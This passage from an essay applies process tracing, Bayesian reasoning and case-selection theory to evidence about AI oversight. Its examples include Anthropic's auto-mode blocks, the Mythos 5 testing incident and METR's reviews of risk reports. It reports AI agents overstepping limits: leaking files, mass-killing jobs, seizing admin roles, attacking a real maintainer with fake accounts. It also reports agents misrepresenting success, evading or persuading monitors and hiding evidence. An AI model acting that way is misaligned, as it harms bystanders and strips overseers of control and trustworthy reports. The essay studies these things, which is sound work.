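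The studies disagree more about whether introducing the tool narrowed the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found no change, using a 19-month baseline. Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 6 points among the highest-risk calls. They attribute much of the fall to the rule that makes investigation the default for those calls. But the fault lasted for 30 of the 38 months they studied after the launch, and most of the flags that should have triggered the rule were missing for at least the first 17. The gap may well have narrowed, but the rule can't easily explain all of the change. Two of the Rittenhouse study's three authors also wrote the 2017 report on the tool's development, so an independent check would be useful.

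A researcher who saw only the displayed scores might also have attributed to staff a racial difference that came largely from the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores were more often too high for white children than for Black children. Among calls with the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate those about Black children. Adjusting for whether the score was too high or too low reduced the difference to 0.2 points.

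### What repeated study added

Later studies could test explanations that the first one only proposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that staff might have coped with wrong scores because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on 76 screeners, of whom 11 had worked regularly both before and after the launch, 16 had started afterwards and 49 were temporary. At the same displayed score, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, and this difference did not vary significantly between the groups. Individual screeners therefore don't seem to need experience from before the tool to cope with wrong scores, although new staff may have learned from the 11 who had it.

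Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at dismissed calls, which Fogliato and colleagues' analysis of services had left out. They measured how often staff dismissed a call and the child then entered foster care within six months. After the launch, this fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of calls about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of calls about Black children. This is better evidence about missed cases, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison and doesn't show specifically how staff handled wrong scores.

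Repeating the analyses also showed how much the results depend on data preparation. In the first analysis by Cheng and colleagues, the tool alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and staff using it for 46.5%. With the county's corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer tell which was more accurate. An apparent rise of about 10 points in the investigation rate after the launch also disappeared. Two papers by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova cover the same months, but one puts the investigation rate after the launch at about 45% and the other at about 57%, probably because they made different exclusions. Although several figures changed with the methods, the finding that staff didn't simply copy the tool held.

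All these studies draw on overlapping records from one county, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of studies from different places. Any distortion from hindsight in the recalculated scores would affect every study that used them. Further analysis of these data also can't show whether screeners would have coped with wrong scores if the tool had been their only source of information, because they always had the call itself and the original records to consult.

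## Tracing the causes of one event

The Allegheny studies compared thousands of calls, so they show how staff usually treated wrong scores but not why staff investigated one particular family. Many deployment reports instead describe one occasion on which a mechanism supposedly prevented harm, and they have no comparison group. Social scientists assess such claims using process tracing, which tests rival explanations of one outcome against evidence from inside the case.

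Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its auto mode classifier includes three such stories from inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic writes that auto mode "prevented" all three actions, and that Claude then found a safer path or checked with the user.

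"Prevented" can mean here that the block was sufficient to stop publication or that it was necessary. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the classifier blocked the upload command before it ran, which was sufficient to stop publication by that route. The block may not have been necessary, because the company's network might have stopped the file from reaching an outside site, or the agent might have had no account there. In either case, the file would have stayed private without auto mode. The account mentions no other safeguard and includes no logs, so it can't establish that the block was necessary.

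### From an explanation to its predictions

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a narrative or timeline, because explaining a sequence of events depends on describing it accurately. For the failed upload, the timeline would include when the internal drive returned an error, when Claude issued the publish command, when the classifier responded, and where the file went afterwards.

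The investigator then writes down the proposed explanation and its alternatives. Here, the leak explanation is that the file would have become public without the block. The backup explanation is that something else would have kept it private.

"Without the block" also needs a definition. If the alternative is manual approval, the user might have refused the command, although the paid testers in Anthropic's August study rarely refused dangerous commands. The rest of this example assumes a session with no approval step, which leaves the network and the public site as the most likely backups.

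The investigator next works out what traces each explanation would have left, looks for them, and adjusts the odds between the explanations accordingly. If the leak explanation is right, the log should contain a refusal that came before the command could run, the agent's account should have had permission to post on the site, and the network should have let such traffic through. If a network filter would have stopped the file, the filter's settings from that day should cover the site, and its own log may contain refusals of similar uploads by other people.

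### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test that evidence can provide. Collier illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation somewhat more or less plausible. Straker's pocket contains a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knows nothing about. He may therefore have needed money and planned to make the horse lose, but the bill is far from proof.

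Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but passing one doesn't confirm it. Fitzroy Simpson, a man seen lurking around the stable, would have needed a weapon to kill Straker. He had one, so he remains a suspect.

Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, but failing it doesn't eliminate the explanation. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", for example, someone put opium in the stable boy's curried mutton. The maid had carried the dish from Straker's household, so the plan to drug him must have started there.

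A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. One piece of evidence rarely does both, but several together may. Holmes, for example, rules out that Simpson killed Straker or that Straker killed himself, and he concludes from weaker clues that the horse killed Straker, its trainer, with a kick.

Finding a cause by elimination requires a complete list of possible causes. An engineer who shows that the network filter wouldn't have stopped the file hasn't shown that the file would have become public, because the code-sharing site might scan new files for secrets and reject them.

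The same clue can also serve as different tests, depending on what the investigator assumes. Simpson, for example, seems timid. If a timid man could never commit a savage murder, Simpson fails a hoop test and is innocent. If a timid man is only unlikely to commit one, Simpson's manner is a straw-in-the-wind test, which weakly suggests that he is innocent but doesn't rule him out.

*The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) explains that each test combines a fact from the case with a generalisation, and is only as strong as that generalisation. The most reliable generalisations are often close to truisms about events that follow each other immediately. For example, a command that the classifier refuses does not run, provided that the software works. The generalisation that a file on a public site harms the company is much less certain.

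### The tests as likelihood ratios

Few real clues are strictly necessary or sufficient. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier credits Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs with treating necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree, and he recommends Andrew Bennett's summary of their approach. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) goes further by using explicit Bayesian reasoning to rework Fairfield's earlier analysis of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, which had used the four tests.

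Their approach relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | explanation) / P(evidence | rival)

This is the rule that Dion applied to revolutions, written in odds so that several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together. The four tests then become four combinations of probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented:

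| Test | Probability of the evidence if the explanation is true | Probability if the rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if sought and not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.61 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival explanation. Weak evidence can add up. Five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 7.6, which would raise a 50% probability to 88%. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Five entries that one program wrote to one log may all be wrong for the same reason, so they count for little more than one.

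The ratios also account for Mahoney's refinement to the original scheme, which is that passing a hoop test can be strong evidence if few cases would pass it. His example comes from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's work on Kerala, an Indian state where they believed women had relatively high status. High status should lead to outcomes such as high female literacy and long life expectancy for women. Kerala had both and most of India didn't, so this evidence would have been unlikely if the claim were false.

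Mahoney's other refinement is that failing to find a smoking gun is informative when one would usually be there. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala ate too few calories. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed that they did. Such undernutrition was common across India but comparatively rare in Kerala, which counted heavily against the claim.

### Would the file have become public?

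All the probabilities in this example are **invented for illustration**. The investigator starts with even odds between the leak explanation and the backup explanation.

Suppose the log shows that the classifier denied the command before it could run. Such a record has a probability of 0.99 under the leak explanation, allowing for a small chance of a logging fault, and 0.90 under the backup explanation, because the other safeguard might have acted first. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so the probability of the leak explanation rises from 50% to 52%.

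The denial is probably the easiest evidence for a company to publish, but it hardly helps to choose between these explanations. It is a hoop test, so its absence would matter much more. If the log showed no denial before execution, the ratio would be 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1, and the probability would fall to about 9%.

The investigator then looks for an ungated session, meaning one without auto mode, in which the same command put a file on the same public site from the same network and with the same kind of account. Finding one has a probability of 0.60 under the leak explanation and 0.05 under the backup explanation. It isn't zero under the latter because somebody might have switched the filter off that day. The ratio is 12, so

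1 × 1.1 × 12 = 13.2, and 13.2 / 14.2 = 93%.

If the investigator searches and finds no such session, the ratio is (1 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.42. The odds become 1.1 × 0.42 = 0.46, and the probability falls to 32%.

"Not found" could describe two very different situations, though. Perhaps nobody ever tried the command in an ungated session, or perhaps somebody did and another safeguard refused it. The table separates them:

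| Result of the search | Probability under the leak explanation | Probability under the backup explanation | Ratio | Final probability of the leak explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command published a file | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 93% |
| No published file, reason unknown | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 32% |
| Another safeguard refused the command | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 4% |
| Nobody had tried the command | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1.09 | 54% |

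The 32% figure also depends on ungated sessions being common enough for the search to have a good chance of finding one. They may be rare, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for its own staff. If the chances of finding one were 0.06 and 0.005, a successful search would still give a ratio of 12, but an unsuccessful search would lower the probability only from 52%, its value without a search, to 51%.

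A company could test the backup without waiting for a suitable session, by switching off the classifier and sending a harmless file to the public site from the same account and network. This seeded test would be better evidence than a search through old sessions, as long as nobody had changed the network settings since the incident.

The 0.60 and the 0.05 are the investigator's judgements, and would be even with real logs, but a reader who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate. Someone who initially gives the leak explanation a 20% chance ends at 77% on the same evidence, as does someone who starts with even odds but gives the ungated session a ratio of 3. With the investigator's probabilities, only a reader who started below about 7% would remain below 50% after both pieces of evidence.

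That reply has some merit because it shows where two people disagree, but it can't make a poor guess accurate. Collier recalls another story in which Holmes insists that "the odds are enormous" against two events being a coincidence, but they turn out to be barely connected. The 93% is better read as "fairly likely" than as a measurement.

### Rivals that can both be true

In 2017 the political scientist Sherry Zaks pointed out that explanations offered as rivals are not always mutually exclusive. Collier accepts this in his addendum and says the tests are far more useful once investigators allow for it. The calculation above compares only two explanations, and it gives wrong results if both can be true or if there is a third.

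Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) reply in *Understanding Bayesianism* that Bayes' rule holds universally, and that overlapping explanations should be rewritten to exclude each other. In their murder example, Adam and Bertrand might both be involved, so the possible explanations are that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, or that Bertrand lured the victim and Adam did the killing.

This can change the answer for the upload. Suppose the backup explanation covers two possibilities. One is a network filter, with a starting probability of 40%, and the other is a colleague who would have deleted the file before any outsider read it, with a starting probability of 10%. An ungated session that published a file is strong evidence against the filter but not against the colleague, who acts only after publication. If the probability of that session is 0.60 given the colleague and 0.01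 given the filter, the leak explanation ends at 84% instead of 93%, and most of the remaining probability goes to the colleague.

### Explaining something that did not happen

An investigator can work backwards from the published file to trace the causes of a real leak, but a prevented leak leaves no published file, and many different conditions might explain its absence.

Political scientists have faced this problem with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. Collier discusses Nina Tannenwald's explanation that horror at their first use created a taboo that later restrained American leaders. Before she could argue that the taboo caused anything, she had to establish whether people had reacted with horror, how widespread the reaction was, and whether it amounted to a taboo. She used official documents, memoirs and biographies, and concentrated on military crises, when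 leaders had a decision to make.

The failure of the upload is easier to explain than most non-events because Claude attempted it, using a specific command at a specific time. A company that says its monitor deterred leaks all year has no such attempt to examine.

Even if the block prevented publication, it may not have prevented harm. Suppose there was a 93% chance that the file would have become public without the block, an 80% chance that it contained confidential information, and a 50% chance that an outsider would then have read it before someone took it down. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 37% chance that the block averted harm.

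The other two incidents need different evidence. For the mass deletion, a useful hoop test is whether the agent's account had permission to stop those jobs. If it did, the loss would also depend on how recently the jobs had saved their progress. For the billing request, the administrative role would have done no damage until somebody misused it, so the block removed a risk but may not have prevented actual harm.

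### Searching complete logs

A company that runs AI agents may have a record of every command, every result and often the model's written reasoning, whereas historians have only the documents that survive. The company can also search millions of other sessions for comparisons.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

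A search can therefore miss things, which makes finding nothing weaker evidence. In the upload example, if the search detects only 70% of the relevant sessions, finding nothing lowers the probability to 40% instead of 32%.

Large logs also make it easier to choose evidence after the fact. If an investigator checks 20 independent details, and each has a 10% chance of looking suspicious even if the rival explanation is true, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. An account that mentions only the suspicious details will seem much stronger than it is.

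One remedy is to decide in advance what would count as evidence. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes contribution tracing, which gives evaluators explicit criteria for collecting data and is meant to reduce confirmation bias. Unplanned evidence can still be useful, since, as Mahoney notes, a detective may stumble on a decisive clue and think of the right hypothesis only afterwards. A fair compromise is to accept such clues, list everything else the investigator checked, and look for a new prediction that the clue didn't suggest.

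The company that holds the logs may have an interest in the answer. A reader who can't see the logs has only the company's statement about them, so the likelihood ratio should apply to that statement. If there is a 10% chance that the company would report a matching ungated session when none existed, perhaps because it defined "the same command" loosely, the ratio falls from 12 to 4.4 and the final probability from 93% to 83%. Letting an outsider read the logs would reverse most of that drop.

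### Replaying an incident

Researchers can restart an AI model from a point shortly before an incident, change the information it has and watch what it does, whereas nobody can rerun a nuclear crisis with one fact changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, restarted a model in this way after an incident in July 2026.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In one test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute didn't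 yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

A natural explanation was that the model falsely believed its targets were not real people, since it had called them "personas". If so, it should stop on learning that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks, from the point where it was about to submit the code. They added facts indicating that the maintainer was real, then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access.

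With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Yet after about four, when asked directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. The researchers then kept the 16 additions and inserted an explicit instruction not to attack. The model attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

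These results count heavily against the explanation that the model attacked because it lacked the facts. The model may still have held a belief in spite of the facts, and Järviniemi and colleagues favour a similar explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is almost no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

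A model can act differently each time researchers replay it from the same point, so they have to compare rates across many runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs in the original tests. If a change reduced the attack rate from 100% to 95%, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing an attack in all 25 of 25 runs, and so no effect. Because these replays began just before the model submitted the code, they are better evidence about why it continued than about why it started.

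A model may also recognise the replay as a simulation. It might then attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, most of the newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect a test. The lower attack rates alone therefore don't show whether the newer models behave better or are better at detecting tests.

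Models don't always recognize that a run is simulated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated runs that the models tested couldn't reliably tell from real deployment data. Newer models may be better at telling them apart.

A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on such reasoning and say they couldn't have understood the incident without it, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify it. It seems best to treat it as weak evidence and a source of hypotheses. The effect of the instruction not to attack is stronger evidence because it appears in the model's actions.

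Anthropic could examine the failed upload with a replay that restarts Claude from just before the block, replaces the classifier's refusal with an error from a network filter, and simulates several public sites. If Claude gave up or asked the user in nearly every run, the filter would be a credible backup. If Claude often moved on to a site the filter didn't cover, the case for the classifier would be stronger.

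## Why this case, and who reported it

How a case was chosen affects what readers can infer from it about other cases. Anthropic chose the failed upload, and the two other cases published with it, from everything auto mode had blocked inside the company. Even if all three blocks prevented harm, most of the others may have been needless interruptions.

### Seven ways to choose a case

In 2008 the political scientists Jason Seawright and John Gerring described seven types of case by how each relates to a larger population. Suppose a researcher has figures from 40 companies whose employees approve an AI agent's riskier actions. In general, the longer reviewers spend on each action, the fewer incidents the company has. The researcher could then choose cases in these ways:

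| Type | Which companies to study | What the study could support |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | One with about as many incidents as its review time predicts | An account of how longer review prevents incidents in ordinary companies |
| Diverse | Several, from the shortest review times to the longest | Whether that account holds across the range, but not how common each kind of company is |
| Extreme | The one with the longest reviews or the most incidents | New ideas about causes and effects, for testing elsewhere |
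| Deviant | One with long reviews and many incidents anyway | A cause that the original explanation left out |
| Influential | One whose removal would noticeably change the overall pattern | A check on whether the pattern depends on a mistake or an oddity |
| Most similar | Two with the same agent and similar work but different review times | An estimate of what longer review does, if the two have no hidden differences |
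| Most different | Two with little in common except long reviews and few incidents | Grounds for ruling out some rival explanations |

At the deviant company, for example, the researcher might find that reviewers spend their time reading the agent's summary of its work, which leaves out its mistakes. That would improve the theory, but it wouldn't show how many other companies have the same problem. The most-different comparison is weakened by the fact that two companies can have few incidents for unrelated reasons.

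Nobody can identify a company as typical, deviant or influential without figures for other companies. People who write deployment reports rarely have those figures, so "a typical enterprise deployment" is usually a guess. Most write about the deployment they happen to work on. Picking one at random wouldn't help much, because a random sample of only a few cases can easily be unrepresentative, as Seawright and Gerring point out.

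### Hard cases and easy ones

Harry Eckstein argued in 1975 that one well-chosen case can test a theory. His "crucial case" must fit the theory if the theory is valid, or must be one that no rival theory could fit equally well. Such cases are rare, so he also proposed using least-likely cases, where supporters would expect the theory to fail, and most-likely cases, where they would expect it to succeed. Success in a least-likely case is stronger support for the theory, and failure in a most-likely case is stronger evidence against it.

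A classic example is Robert Michels's study of European socialist parties before the First World War. Michels thought a small elite comes to rule every large organisation, and he found this even in parties devoted to democracy, where it seemed least likely. Jack Levy (2008) calls this reasoning from the least likely case to others the "Sinatra inference", after the song about making it in New York and therefore anywhere.

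For an approval step, a least-likely case might be a company whose tired reviewers handle hundreds of requests a day from an agent that makes subtle mistakes. A most-likely case would have specialists checking a few obvious dangers. Anthropic's August test was close to a most-likely case for human approval, since the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were under evaluation. They blocked only 13.6% of the commands, which is strong evidence against relying on people to catch danger one prompt at a time, although the routine prompts around each command made the job harder. The classifier's 89% is a less impressive success because the case was easy. Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests were much harder, so the classifier's poor result on them doesn't refute the claim that it handles obvious dangers well.

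Bayes' rule shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two theories, that an approval step works widely and that it works only in easy settings. With **invented probabilities** of success, the results are:

| Setting | Success if it works widely | Success if it works only in easy settings | Belief that it works widely, after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
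| Easy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |

A success in the hard setting is eight times as probable under the first theory as under the second. In the easy setting, the likelihood ratio for a success is only 1.2, because both theories predict success. A failure is more informative in the easy setting than in the hard one.

A success supports one theory over its rival only if it was less likely under the rival. If success in the hard setting had a 5% chance under both theories, perhaps because reviewers there could catch a mistake only by luck, a reader who gave the theory a 50% chance of being right beforehand should still give it 50% after a success.

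The author also has to judge the difficulty before seeing the result. Almost any deployment has some difficulty, such as new staff, an old database or a rushed launch, and an author with a success to report will be tempted to mention it. Suppose half of all settings are easy and half hard, and authors call every successful setting hard. The label then carries no information. A success has an average probability of 0.675 under the first theory and 0.425 under the second, so it raises the reader's belief in the first theory to 61% instead of 89%. A dated test plan that predicted trouble or a critic's public prediction of failure would justify the higher figure.

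Even an honest advance judgement doesn't help if the company tries the step in ten hard settings and reports only one where it worked. Assuming the results are independent, a step that works widely will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a step that works only in easy settings still has a 40% chance of doing so. The reader's belief that the step works widely should therefore rise only to 71%.

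### Starting from the outcome

Choosing cases by how they turned out is called selection on the outcome. In 1990, Barbara Geddes showed how it had misled scholars of economic development. They had noticed that the governments of fast-growing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes examined a much wider range of developing countries and found that many slow-growing ones had repressed their unions too, and that there was little sign of a relationship between repression and growth.

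Readers can easily make the same error with success stories about AI oversight. If ten companies with excellent safety records all review their agents' logs every week, the reviews may be the reason for those records, or companies with terrible records may do the same reviews.

Collections of incident reports have the opposite fault, since they contain only failures. Here is an **invented example** with 1,000 deployments:

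| | Deployments | Serious incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an approval step | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Without one | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Deployments in which a person approved the agent's actions had serious incidents a third as often as deployments without this step. Someone who reads only the 48 incident reports may still conclude that approval is useless, because three-quarters of those deployments had it. Calculating either rate also requires data on the 952 deployments without a serious incident, which the reports leave out.

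One way around the problem is to collect sessions regardless of how they ended, which allows researchers to estimate rates that an incident archive can't supply. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so the figures may not hold for companies that keep their sessions private.

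Selecting cases by their outcome is legitimate only for testing whether some condition is necessary for that outcome, as Dion argued in reply to critics such as Geddes. Only cases that have the outcome can refute such a claim. Someone who thinks that serious agent failures happen only after human review has lapsed should therefore look for a serious failure that happened without a lapse, and an incident archive is a good place to search.

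The defence has two limits here. First, incident reports alone can't show whether lapses are just as common in deployments that never fail. If they are, the condition might be necessary but trivial. Second, the defence requires an archive that includes failures regardless of their cause. If companies readily publish incidents they can blame on an inattentive employee but keep quiet about those where careful reviewers were fooled, the archive will lack the cases that would refute the claim.

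### Which results get published

Suppose that an oversight mechanism succeeds in 3 of 10 organisations, and that organisations publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The share of published reports that show success is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 77%.

Out of 100 organisations, 24 publish a success and seven publish a failure. The other 69 publish nothing, and 63 of those had failures. Every report is true, but a reader who averages all 31 will conclude that the mechanism usually works, when it failed at 70 of the 100 organisations.

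The calculation is simpler in odds. The true odds of success are 3 to 7, and a success is eight times as likely to be published as a failure, so the odds among published reports are 24 to 7, or about 77% successes. If successes were only twice as likely to be published, 46% of the reports would show success. A reader could reverse the calculation to recover the true rate, but only if they knew how many organisations tried the mechanism and published nothing.

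Publication can also favour failures. Journalists and security researchers have little reason to write about an approval step that worked. If the step succeeded in 70% of organisations, but outsiders described 2% of the successes and 40% of the failures, only about 10% of their accounts would describe a success. Company blogs and incident archives can give opposite impressions of the same mechanism, and averaging them wouldn't correct the bias in either.

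### What an outside reviewer adds

A developer's own staff can see the most internal evidence, but they usually also have the strongest interest in a good result. Most outsiders have less at stake and see little of that evidence, though developers have recently begun to give some of them access to it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used its models to argue that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and that even without this error the survey was too small and too loosely worded to establish much. METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence that appeared later, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

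In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning AI models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in mid-July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. For instance, Anthropic's test of covert abilities didn't properly cover a model persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later did in real incidents. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) summarises the review's findings in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

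The internal version included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded, which Anthropic left out of the public version. According to 春夏冬, these examples convinced the reviewers that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested, and that the risk was higher on two of the paths by which a model might sabotage safety research. The reviewers recommended publishing four of the withheld items. A careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic and couldn't have discovered this from the text. An account of how a monitor failed could also help an attacker, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to look better.

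Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. That is reassuring about this review but less so about reviews in general, because a developer with a veto can keep unfavorable reviews from being published, and a reviewer who fears a veto might soften the findings.

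### Reasons for keeping evidence private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The motive for withholding the second kind can be about safety as well as commercial interest. If a developer believes that AI progress is already dangerously fast, publishing a method that speeds up its rivals could increase the risk the report describes.

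Readers can still miss important evidence. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to list, in general terms, the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

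*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report described a large speed-up of the company's research from AI, but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

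### The terms of access in 2026

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. 春夏冬 describes three levels of access for evaluators. In November, OpenAI set out its own terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ mainly in scope and in control over publication:

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | Developer's control over publication |
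|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Anthropic, narrow access | Whatever Anthropic selects for one limited study | Must approve publication |
| Anthropic, wider access | More than for a limited study | No veto, but can redact within set categories |
| Anthropic, employee-like access (METR) | Roughly what its own risk team sees | No veto, but can redact within set categories |
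| OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Six METR staff have the employee-like access, which excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic argues that architecture rarely matters to a risk assessment, and that evaluators who also work with competitors could leak it by accident. That seems a reasonable default, and staff can approve exceptions. Anthropic also decides whether information falls into a category it may redact, though METR can state what access it received.

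The terms of a particular publication may differ from those in a general announcement. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for the November assessment, which is a broader permission than one limited to a short list of categories. Delay also matters, since the developer may have replaced a monitor by the time a finding about it is published.

Access doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no funding from those companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models. This access is in some tension with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend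 on it financially or operationally.

METR lacks a regulator's power, as Gyges says, but a reader of a risk report mainly needs someone who can notice errors and is free to publish them. METR has published several findings unwelcome to Anthropic, though we can't tell from them whether it held back others.

More published evidence would reduce the need for trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view, which would also expose incompetent or overly friendly evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific claims. Apollo's approach would work better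 for a claim such as "the monitor covers every internal agent", and Cotra's for a risk the developer has made no claims about.

### Testing whether the record is complete

Outside reviewers can also make a developer's records more complete. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins by Claude missed transcripts that the company found only in August, while assembling material for METR.

Even reviewers who see every record can miss misbehaviour that the records leave out. METR's *Updates* describes an October 2026 post warning that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The post calls for developers to treat the tools that record what these systems do as critical to security and protect them accordingly. A short list of incidents could therefore mean either that the models behave well or that they hide their misbehaviour.

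One of the main recommendations in METR's October review would help to separate these possibilities. 春夏冬 reports that METR recommended end-to-end red-teaming of Anthropic's monitoring, in which testers play the attacker and try to get past the whole system. These staged attacks would test how complete the developer's incident log is. Suppose the testers stage ten harmful episodes and six end up in the log. If real misbehaviour is about as easy to detect, a log with 12 real incidents implies about 20 in total. With only ten staged episodes, that estimate would be very rough.

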